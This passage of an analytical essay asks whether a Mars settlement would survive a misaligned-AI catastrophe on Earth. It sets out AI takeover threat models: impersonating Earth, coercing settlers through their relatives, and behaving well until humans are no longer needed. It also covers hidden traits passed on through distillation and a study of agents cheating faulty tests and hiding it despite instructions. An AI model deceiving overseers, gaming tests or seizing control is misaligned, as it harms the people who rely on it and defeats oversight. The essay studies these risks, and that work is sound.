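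One part of Turchin's argument applies less well to Mars. Turchin expects an escaped AI on Earth to make money online, order parts and hire people who never learn whom they are working for. It would have fewer opportunities to do this in a town of 1,000 people, where there are no anonymous suppliers and neighbours would notice someone building a machine nobody had asked for. An AI that arrived by radio might be clever but have very few resources, unless robots and computers ran much of the settlement. The extent of this automation would depend on the software the settlers had brought.

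Turchin proposes that astronomers keep the source of an alien signal secret, refuse to run any program it contains and jam it if necessary. Settlers could adopt similar rules for signals from Earth, or go further and cut all links with the planet. An attacker would need to find only one weakness that the settlers had missed in their own systems.

### Working through the settlers

An AI that controlled Earth could probably pretend that it didn't. It could keep sending news, software updates and greetings from relatives. Digital signatures would be of limited use to the settlers, because they prove only that the sender holds a particular secret key, which the AI might have taken. Asking relatives about childhood memories would not help much either if the AI had the family's emails or could still question the family.

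The light delay would help an AI impersonate someone on Earth. Settlers would be used to exchanging recorded messages and waiting for replies, so the AI could take several minutes to answer even an unexpected question without arousing suspicion.

An AI might not need to deceive the settlers. Nearly all the early settlers would have family on Earth, and the AI could threaten to harm those relatives or promise to spare them. It could also offer a faction the tools to take over the settlement. Perhaps only a few people would accept, but in a sealed town one person with access to the air plant, the airlock controls or the radio could be enough. Requiring two people to approve any dangerous action, as is done with nuclear weapons, would make this harder, and so would the settlers' knowledge of one another. These are sensible protections against a human spy, but it is hard to say how well they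 would work against an AI much better at persuasion than any human.

### Ending the supplies

An AI could kill the settlers of a Mars settlement that depended on Earth without attacking it, by no longer sending ships or by using the launch sites for something else. The settlers would then survive only until they ran out of something essential.

A misaligned AI could cause a Mars settlement to die out without being hostile to the settlers or even considering them. If it killed everyone on Earth and then ignored Mars, a settlement that relied on imports from Earth would still die. The AI's motives matter only after the settlers can live without those imports.

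The AI might also benefit from continuing the deliveries. It could use each one to send machines or software of its choosing, and settlers still receiving cheap parts would have less reason to make their own. If the deliveries suddenly stopped, the settlers would at least know that something was wrong.

### Would the AI have a reason to pursue them?

Some writers are more hopeful that distance would protect settlers. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) asks whether AI explains why nobody has detected other civilisations. It argues that the threat eases once people and AI no longer share a limited space, and suggests using remote outposts to study advanced AI safely. But an AI that can send ships and signals to Mars effectively shares the settlers' space, so living on another planet would give them independence only if the AI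 could not reach them or did not try.

Many people who worry about AI think that it would do both. *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate*, a summary of an online debate about refuges, includes the judgement that a colony would be "about as useful as a warm scarf" against AI. Nathan Bouscal, a participant, said he had not heard significant disagreement on this, even from supporters of a colony. This is evidence of what a small group believed, and the summary gives little argument for their view.

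The argument usually offered is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to remove possible threats. An AI that cared only about something on Earth would still lose it if the settlers later destroyed it or built a rival AI that did. Let C be the cost of an attack, L the loss that the settlers might one day cause, and p the chance that attacking now would prevent that loss. The attack is worthwhile to the AI if:

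pL > C

Suppose the AI controls an economy the size of today's, which produces roughly $120 trillion a year, and an attack on Mars costs $12 billion. If the settlers might one day cost the AI a year's output, the attack is worthwhile as long as the chance of that loss is above one in 10,000. A signal would cost far less than a fleet, so an even smaller chance would make one worthwhile.

An AI that cared less about the future might decide differently. If it valued each year 5% less than the one before, a loss 100 years away would count for less than a hundredth as much as the same loss today, and the threshold would rise to about 1.7%. At 20% a year, no threat that distant would justify an attack. A settlement that looked harmless for the next century might then be safe for now. The AI could still decide to attack as the settlers grew stronger, so a peaceful decade would not prove they were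 safe.

Other misaligned AIs might be unable to leave Earth. An AI could need less ability to kill everyone than to maintain the infrastructure it needs afterwards. For example, it might help to release an engineered pathogen, then stop working when the unmaintained power stations failed. Two AIs might destroy each other in a war that also killed everyone on Earth, or a fault might lead an AI to pursue a foolish plan until it broke down. A self-sufficient settlement could outlive all of these AIs, so its chance of surviving an AI catastrophe is not zero.

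The case for Mars is much weaker if an AI would leave the settlers alone only because they were few, distant and harmless. It would probably leave the people of a remote island alone for the same reasons. The Sentinelese, for example, live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, reject contact with outsiders and are no threat to anyone's plans. An AI looking for possible rivals would have more reason to attack self-sufficient settlers on Mars, who might well be a threat because they would have reactors, rockets and perhaps factories that made computer chips.

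The islanders also affect q directly, because q counts only cases in which Earth's population is lost. Imagine 100 cases in which a misaligned AI takes over Earth, and suppose that in 20 of them it would not pursue the settlers. Suppose also that in 18 of those 20 it would spare some islanders, so those 18 would not count towards q. In the other 82 cases, everyone on Earth would die, and the AI would leave Mars alone in only two. If its attacks on Mars always succeeded, q could be no higher than 2 in 82, or about 2.4%, rather than 20%.

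Mars could still be valuable in the 18 cases where islanders survived. An AI that occupied the rest of Earth might never let them grow beyond a few villages, which would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction. Settlers on Mars might have better prospects, provided the AI didn't object to their using the planet.

The AI might also kill the islanders unintentionally. It could make Earth uninhabitable by covering the land with factories or heating the oceans with waste energy, while leaving Mars unchanged. This is the strongest case for Mars as protection against a superintelligence, but it requires an AI that would use up Earth and leave Mars alone. An AI might do so if its goal concerned only Earth, such as making as much of some product as possible there. An AI whose goal had no such limit would have the same use for the materials on Mars, whether or not anyone lived there.

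## Why would settlers bring Earth's AI software with them?

A hostile AI on Earth would need a way to attack a settlement on Mars. A flaw in software that the settlers had brought with them would already be there. The case that distance gives no protection from such a flaw has four premises:

1. A settlement needs AI to run its life support, industry and robots.
2. That AI comes from the few developers that supply Earth.
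3. Copies of an AI share the original's flaws.
4. A flaw that led an AI to destroy Earth's population would also act on Mars.

If all four hold, the settlers would bring the dangerous software with them before anything goes wrong on Earth, so it wouldn't have to follow them later. A quarantine on arrival would probably find nothing, because the software would still be working normally.

The core of the argument comes from Turyshev, who warns that shared software and command systems could cause losses on both planets together, and that AI-assisted engineering adds its own risks from shared software and misuse. The warning covers ordinary faults as well as AI. The four premises are a reconstruction, and the last, about an AI that destroys Earth's population, goes well beyond Turyshev's claims.

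The argument matters most for an AI that could not attack Mars from Earth or had no reason to. Suppose an AI killed everyone on Earth and had a 90% chance of then killing the settlers by ship or signal. Their conditional survival probability, q, would be at most 10%. If their own software also killed them in half of the remaining cases, q would be at most 5%.

### Why a settlement would need AI

The light delay would prevent people on Earth from operating most machinery on Mars directly. Turyshev derives that a remote operator can keep a repeating movement steady only if each cycle lasts at least eight times as long as a signal's round trip. That minimum is about 20 seconds for the Moon and between 48 minutes and nearly six hours for Mars. An operator on Earth could therefore tell a robot which valve to replace, but a person or program on Mars would have to keep the robot's hand from crushing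 it.

Without good AI software, a small settlement would not have enough people to both help its robots and do other work. In one of Turyshev's examples, 100 robots each need 30 minutes of human help a day, or 50 hours in total. At that rate, a settlement of 1,000 people with 5,000 robots would need all of its 500 or so workers to help the robots. If better software cut the help to five minutes per robot a day, about a sixth of those workers would be enough.

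AI could also speed up repairs. Turyshev describes a repair that takes 18 hours: eight to find the fault, four waiting for someone to start, four to replace the part and two to test it. If AI cut the diagnosis to one hour, the repair would take 11 hours. With only about 16 hours before carbon dioxide reached the top of its control range, saving those seven hours could matter a great deal. Saving them would make almost no difference if the settlers had to wait 30 days for the part.

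The AI software might be running before anyone moves in. In *Elon Musk's plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026), Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, says that robots will build the settlement before people arrive. In *Elon Musk's proposed pay package in SpaceX's IPO filing*, Roytburg (2026) reasons that a colony would need robots to build habitats, grow food and make fuel, and that their AI would have to run on Mars because of the light delay.

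A settlement may still not need a general-purpose AI to control its air supply. Turyshev points out that greater autonomy doesn't have to mean an unconstrained general-purpose controller. A simple fixed program can open a valve when the pressure drops, and a program trained only to recognise failing pumps can't plan a takeover. The model of 110 settlers living without computers suggests that people might even manage without AI.

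The first premise is therefore strong for a small settlement with modern industry and weak for one that only needs to survive. Settlers might still use a general model for most jobs, because writing and testing hundreds of specialised programs would take far more work. They could limit the danger by letting the model read reports and write advice, but not directly control the air, water or power.

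### Where the software would come from

If SpaceX built the settlement, it would probably use its own AI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors in its share sale, describes xAI as "an integral pillar" of the company. In a memo on the merger with xAI, quoted by Fortune (2026), Musk wrote that data centres in space would help fund and enable "an entire civilization on Mars". xAI develops the Grok models, and about 117 million people a month were using their AI features by the end of March 2026. Settlers who used Grok would run the same software as many people on Earth.

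The robots would probably come from Musk's companies too. Gerut (2026) reports in *‘Pure insanity’* that Musk plans to use robots to build factories on the Moon, then apply that experience to a Martian colony of a million people. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that by then Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots could well be doing most of the heavy work.

SpaceX has been more cautious about these plans in its formal disclosures. According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), the company warned investors that its planned settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and might never be commercially viable.

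Early settlers could not easily train their own model to replace an imported one. SpaceX's two main groups of AI data centres provide about one gigawatt of computing power, roughly 50 times the electricity that Turyshev's 1,000-person settlement would use in total. SpaceX's AI business spent about $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Running a finished model takes far less power than training one, so a small settlement could use a leading AI long before it could make one.

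SpaceX's prospectus calls humanity's reliance on Earth a "single point of failure". Its examples of threats are asteroids, volcanoes, changes in the Sun and global conflicts, but not AI, which Musk has elsewhere called a danger. A settlement that depended on one group of companies for its rockets, communications, robots and AI would have a single point of failure of its own. Settlers could reduce that risk by buying from several developers, though only a few make the most capable models.

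### AI already used for Mars missions

An AI from one of those developers has already planned drives on Mars. The Perseverance rover made the first AI-planned drives on another world on 8 and 10 December 2025. According to NASA, its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) carried out the test with Anthropic, using Anthropic's Claude models.

Human planners normally guide the rover by choosing waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in a special language for rovers.

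The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. They made only small changes. In one place, ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor, so the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

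Claude ran on Earth, and Perseverance received only the finished commands. A separate program on the rover, AutoNav, helps it steer around obstacles between waypoints. The drives therefore show that a mission can use a commercial model for work on Mars, but they don't show such a model running there.

JPL and Anthropic would both like to go further. Matt Wallace, manager of JPL's Exploration Systems Office, imagines intelligent systems aboard rovers, helicopters and drones, and calls this the technology needed to prepare for a permanent human presence on the Moon. Anthropic suggests that a general AI assistant could monitor astronauts' life support on missions to the Moon and Mars. The JPL engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes. Similar time savings would appeal to settlers with too few workers.

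### What copying does to a flaw

A trained AI model consists largely of its model weights, the numbers it learned in training. An exact copy of the weights has the same flaws as the original, so a backup doesn't protect against them. Two pumps from the same factory, by contrast, differ slightly and wear at different rates, so one may keep working after the other breaks.

Turyshev gives an example of how much a shared fault can matter. In it, two robots each break down about once in five years. If the breakdowns are independent, cutting the repair time from 48 hours to six reduces the rate of losing both robots at once by a factor of eight. But if a shared fault also disables both robots about once in 1,000 years, the faster repairs reduce that rate by a factor of only 1.36. Faster repairs don't prevent the shared fault, which becomes by far the most likely way to lose both robots.

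This shows that copies contain the same flaw, but not that they will fail at the same time or in the same way. Experiments are needed to measure how often copies and related models fail together.

### Three ways to supply the AI

Settlers could use models on Earth over a live link, run local copies that developers on Earth kept updating, or run local copies and allow no changes to them. None of these arrangements removes every danger. Turyshev does not compare them, so this comparison is also a reconstruction.

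| Arrangement | If Earth's AI turns hostile | If Earth falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| Live link to models on Earth | The settlers are taking instructions from the hostile AI | All the AI services stop at once |
| Local copies with updates from Earth | The next update could be an attack, and the current copy may share the flaw | The copies keep running, but fixes and replacement chips stop coming |
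| Frozen local copy | No harmful update can arrive, but any flaw from before the freeze remains | The copy keeps running until its hardware wears out |

NASA used something like a live link to Earth for the Perseverance drives, with human engineers checking each plan. A link like this suits work that can wait, such as planning a mine or designing a spare part. People in a leaking building cannot wait for instructions as a rover can, so the settlers would need separate emergency software that kept working if the link failed.

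A live link would be the worst arrangement if the AI on Earth turned hostile, because the settlers would be following its advice on medicine, repairs and engineering and might not be able to check it independently. In the Perseverance test, the AI, the simulated rover and the engineers were all on Earth. If a settlement received both its plans and its safety checks from Earth, an AI that controlled Earth would control both.

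Local copies would work without delay. Cantrell expects robots to use advanced AI on central computers rather than carry their own. On Mars, those computers would have to be on the planet or in orbit around it. They would be easier to shut down than thousands of separate robots, but a single fault in them could affect every robot at once.

The local copies would still depend on Earth for updates. If a developer sent updates every month and a hostile AI controlled that developer for a year before anybody noticed, the settlers would have installed about 12 updates that the AI could have tampered with. Refusing all updates would also be risky, because some would fix dangerous faults.

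If the settlers lost contact with Earth, their local copies might not last as long as they expected. A model that had to renew its licence with a server on Earth would stop working, even if nothing on Mars had broken. Turyshev counts software checks by people on Earth as outside support if the settlers can't do without them. So a settlement that makes all its own equipment is still not independent if it needs experts on Earth to approve each change to its programs.

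Freezing a copy of the software would protect the settlers from any flaws that developers introduced later. The copy might also be too old or too weak to be superintelligent, even if its successors on Earth became so. But any flaw already hidden in the copy would remain, and the model's behaviour could still change as the settlers gave it new problems and perhaps new powers.

A frozen copy also needs working computers, so the settlers could run it only as long as they had suitable chips. Radiation can damage chips gradually or destroy them in a single event, and Turyshev argues that each new generation of computing hardware needs its own tests. Turyshev also recommends controlling essential safety functions separately, so that they stay available while the computers are being replaced. This separation would also help if the settlers had to switch off an AI they no longer trusted.

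### Would the flaw do the same harm on Mars?

The last premise is the weakest, because a flaw may cause a catastrophe only under conditions that exist on Earth but not on Mars. Suppose the flaw is that a model will help anyone who asks to design a deadly pathogen. One of Earth's 8.3 billion people might use it to kill everyone there. The copy on Mars would have the same flaw, but in a settlement of 1,000, far fewer people could exploit it. A catastrophe might also require millions of copies working together, or a race between rival companies, and a small settlement would have neither.

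A misaligned AI that wanted control would have a different reason to behave well on Mars, because it would need the settlers to repair its computers. It would need them less as the settlement became more automated. Robots that could run the mines and chip factories without help from Earth might also be able to run them without people, so the AI could become more dangerous just as the settlement became a useful refuge. The settlers might mistake decades of good behaviour for proof that the software was safe, when it had only been waiting until it could manage without them.

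Copies can also behave differently because people give them different instructions, information and tools. Claude plans a rover's route when given maps and experience from past drives, and drafts emails when asked. But copies that do different jobs can still have the same goal. If that goal was to make as much of some product as possible, no matter where, copies on both planets would have reason to cooperate. If each copy's goal was to gain power for itself, they would be rivals, but the settlers could still be an obstacle to the one on Mars.

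Events on Earth could make the copies behave alike again. A model on Mars might cooperate with its makers only while they could punish or replace it. News that an AI had taken over Earth would reach Mars within minutes, and the model could then conclude that its makers no longer had that power. Cutting communication with Earth would delay that discovery, but the settlers might reveal what had happened by asking the model how to live without supplies from Earth.

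Copying spreads good behaviour as well as bad. If developers on Earth built a well-aligned AI, every copy on Mars could be just as safe and could help the settlers survive an asteroid impact or a war on Earth. This is a good reason to share software, but it doesn't refute the argument about AI catastrophes. A well-aligned AI mainly reduces the risk of losing Earth. If an AI destroys Earth's population anyway, settlers who run a copy of it can no longer assume that theirs is well aligned.

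The settlers would be better off if a different AI from theirs caused the catastrophe on Earth. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance of building an AI that destroys Earth's population. If such a catastrophe happens, the chance that the settlers' own AI is flawed in this way is 100% with one developer, about 50% with two and about 10% with ten. But a catastrophe is also almost ten times as likely with ten developers as with one. If the developers' models shared flaws, the settlers would lose much of the benefit of this variety.

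Settlers could accept all of this and still have good reason to bring the software. Suppose their chance of lasting without imports is 20% without the software and 60% with it. Suppose also that they would escape an AI catastrophe on Earth 10% of the time without the software and 5% of the time with it. If the settlement was ready in time, q for an AI catastrophe would be 2% without the software and 3% with it, because the software triples their chance of lasting without imports but only halves their chance of escaping the catastrophe. But if the copy on Mars always did what the original had done on Earth, q would be zero, however well the software ran the farms and factories.

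## Do copies and relatives of an AI system fail together?

Copies of an AI model share its errors, and models from rival companies share many of them too. But most of the evidence comes from exam questions and programming tasks. Nobody knows how often two AI systems would share a flaw serious enough to destroy a planet's population.

AI systems can go wrong together in three ways. Copies of one model can make the same error because they have the same weights. A new model can inherit a trait from an older one if developers train it on the older model's output. And systems in contact can imitate one another or deliberately coordinate.

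Settlers could bring the danger with them even if the AIs on Earth and Mars never communicated, because the same flaw could lead both to turn against the people around them. If the settlers replaced the imported model with a relative, such as a smaller model trained on its answers, the relative might inherit the flaw. Coordination would add to the danger, because an AI on Earth could tell its copy on Mars when to act. But evidence that AIs don't coordinate would not show that the copy is safe, since it could still have the flaw.

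Copies that share an error don't have to make it at the same moment. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. If a flaw shows up in one decision out of 10,000, and each copy makes 1,000 decisions a day, each will make the error about once every ten days, usually on a different day from the other. The difference in timing would help two robots that can cover for each other, but it would be little help against a flaw that could kill everyone on a planet the first time it showed up there.

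### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its security software. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the software expected 20 input fields but the update supplied 21. The mismatch made the software read memory outside its proper range, which crashed the whole computer. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024).

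CrowdStrike corrected the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). The update didn't affect computers that were offline during that time or those running macOS or Linux, which don't use the faulty file. A Mars settlement that installed updates automatically could have received this one before CrowdStrike corrected it, even with the light delay.

The CrowdStrike failure happened without an attacker or any contact between the machines that crashed. It is a good model of a fault that strikes every copy at once, but a weaker model of a flaw in an AI's goals, which might appear only in certain circumstances. The crashes were also obvious, whereas people might not notice for years if an AI gave subtly bad advice on both planets.

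### Programs written separately

Engineers sometimes guard against shared faults by using several different programs for the same job. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 runs, independently of one another, two or more would fail on the same run about three times in a million.

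The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working alone, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

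But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight versions failed. Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles themselves, which is false in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who have never met make mistakes in the same places.

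Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, its designers accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if they failed independently, not that they are useless. It also warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

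AI coding agents have since produced a similar result. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents in 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. Across a million further cases, two or more of the programs failed together 429 times, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

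Programs produced with different agent software still often failed in the same cases. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%) failed in exactly the same cases, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%).

Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million cases to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the individual failures. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three members share. Running several programs side by side would therefore protect settlers well from unusual faults, but it would give them little protection from faults that many of the programs share.

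A broader test gives some idea of how much protection is lost when AI systems fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

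### Do rival companies' models make different mistakes?

Settlers could ask another company's model for a second opinion, but it would often repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, because each question had three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

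Models from the same company agreed more often, but the difference was small. After allowing for other similarities, Kim and colleagues estimated it at 6.6 percentage points in the larger set and 2.2 in the smaller one. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar ability from other developers. Such comparisons have to allow for the fact that good models often agree because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity as:

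κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The measure, κ, is zero when two models agree only as often as their accuracy would predict, and higher when they make similar mistakes. κ rose with the models' ability. If that trend continues, the most capable AIs, which settlers would most want, will also be the most alike. The study used multiple-choice questions and could not establish what caused the similarity.

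Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. If settlers asked a second AI to check the first one's repair plan, the second might approve an error that it would have made itself.

Newer studies show how little a second or third opinion can add. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally good and their errors all have correlation r, their average forecast is worth as much as that of this many independent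 forecasters:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

However many forecasters the settlers added, the group would never be worth more than 1/r independent forecasters, where r is the correlation between their errors. Similarly, shared causes set a minimum risk of losing both planets. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models estimating quantities. At that level, 30 models are worth 1.65 independent ones, and a million would be worth only 1.7. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so switching to another model helped somewhat.

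A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

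According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), coming from different companies is weak evidence that two AI systems will fail independently, because companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base models, and judge their models with the same tests. An experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) supports this, because a checker from another model family shared just as many errors as one from the same family.

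Settlers might do better by measuring how models differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of questions, though the improvement was modest. On one set of difficult science questions, they gave 7.3 wrong answers per 100, compared with 9.3 for the other groups.

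These studies are direct evidence about whether a second AI would notice the first one's mistakes, but much weaker evidence about a takeover, because wrong exam answers show what a model doesn't know and a takeover would depend on its goals. Companies' models gain knowledge from similar text, but each company does much of the training that shapes behaviour itself, so the models' goals might differ more than their exam errors do. But if standard training methods tended to produce the same bad goal, a model from another company could have it too.

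### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. Settlers might want a small model that runs on few chips, and they could check the training text for anything dangerous. But a model can pick up a trait from text that never mentions it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, to love cats and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and used them to train a second model, the student. After this training, the student was much more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats this design.

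In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the proposed explanation that, if two models have the same starting weights, training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can change behaviour unrelated to numbers.

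Tang and colleagues then used small models to test how much a teacher and student had to share. They compared each student with untreated students that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every untreated one | Typical rise in the preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6 points |
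| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The trait could therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually much more weakly. Larger models gave a similar result in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Two students learned from the same numbers. The one built on Qwen, the teacher's own base model, named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the one built on Llama, another company's model, named it in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction.

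Skills can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and students were trained on those answers. In the most successful version, a student built on the same model as the teacher improved from about 27% to 60% accuracy at counting letters. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its untreated counterpart (9.3%).

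However, a preference can sometimes pass between different models. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave the student the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of its finished text, and a preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. An outsider who buys answers from a company's model usually sees only the text, but a developer making a smaller version of its own model can use all the probabilities.

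The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it often faded when they tested a student with a different opening instruction from the one used in training. One student named the wolf in about 50% of answers with the training instruction and 13% with no instruction, compared with 9% before training. They also found that the effect disappeared when training changed all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues still observed it in a small model whose weights were all trained.

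This fragility makes subliminal learning a less reliable way for a harmful trait to spread, but it also makes the trait harder to detect, because an inspector who used the wrong wording might conclude that a student was safe. A fondness for cats is very different from a desire for control, and none of these experiments shows a takeover plan passing through lists of numbers. But they do show that settlers could not make a relative of Earth's AI safe just by removing suspicious text from its training data.

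### Can bad behaviour spread between AIs?

An AI's behaviour can also change without any new training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat and to report any impossible task. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

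The 94% comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is some evidence that models from different companies can differ more in their conduct than in their exam errors. The difference may not be consistent, though. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

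Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. Warnings worked much better if nobody had accepted the cheat yet. After an honest agent posted one, 20% of agents copied the cheat when it was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

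Vaid also placed a cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Where nobody posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

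The habit of cheating lasted longer when the same agent continued in one conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The weights never changed, so restarting an agent with a clean record may remove most of the effect.

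These agents imitated one another but did not coordinate. Each was trying to finish its own task by a forbidden shortcut, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether AIs on two planets would cooperate in a takeover.

The results apply more directly to the everyday running of a settlement. Suppose a maintenance agent marks a pump as inspected without inspecting it, and the maintenance system accepts the report. Other agents that read the log might start doing the same. A settlement could lose its air supply this way even if none of its AIs was trying to harm anyone.

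### Would a second AI be independent?

If an AI failed on Earth, a second AI from the same company would be a poor safeguard for the settlers. The two might well share a base model, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do. The company would also probably have used much of the same data and many of the same methods for both. Another company's AI would probably be better, but the settlers could not assume it was fully independent.

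A simple formula shows why even a partial connection matters. Let p be the chance that each of two AIs has a flaw that would destroy the population of the planet it runs on, and let r be the correlation between the two flaws. If Earth's AI turns out to have the flaw, the chance that the settlers' AI has it too is:

p + r(1 − p)

If p is 1% and the correlation r is 0, the settlers' risk stays at 1% after the catastrophe on Earth. If r is 0.1, their risk rises to about 11%, and if r is 0.5, to about 50%. Making both AIs ten times safer beforehand would make a catastrophe on Earth less likely, but if r stayed the same, it would hardly change the 11% and 50% figures, because they depend almost entirely on r.

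Nobody has measured r for takeovers. The correlations of 0.59 and 0.77 describe errors in estimates and forecasts, so they can't simply replace r in this formula. Testing the AIs would not determine r either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. If two programs failed independently, each once in a million runs, engineers would need a trillion runs to expect one joint failure.

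Knight and Leveson could measure how often their programs failed together because the failures were common enough to count. Settlers could do the same for their AI systems' ordinary mistakes, such as misread gauges or bad repair plans. They would have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether the systems would join in a takeover.

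## Could a settlement cut its links or build its own AI?

A Mars settlement could stop receiving transmissions from Earth, which would protect it from hostile messages and tampered updates. Ships could still reach it, however, and any flaw in the AI the settlers had brought would remain. Removing the flaw would mean replacing the AI, either with simpler automation or with a model trained on Mars. A new settlement would struggle to do any of this because it would still need parts and expertise from Earth.

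### The argument for isolation

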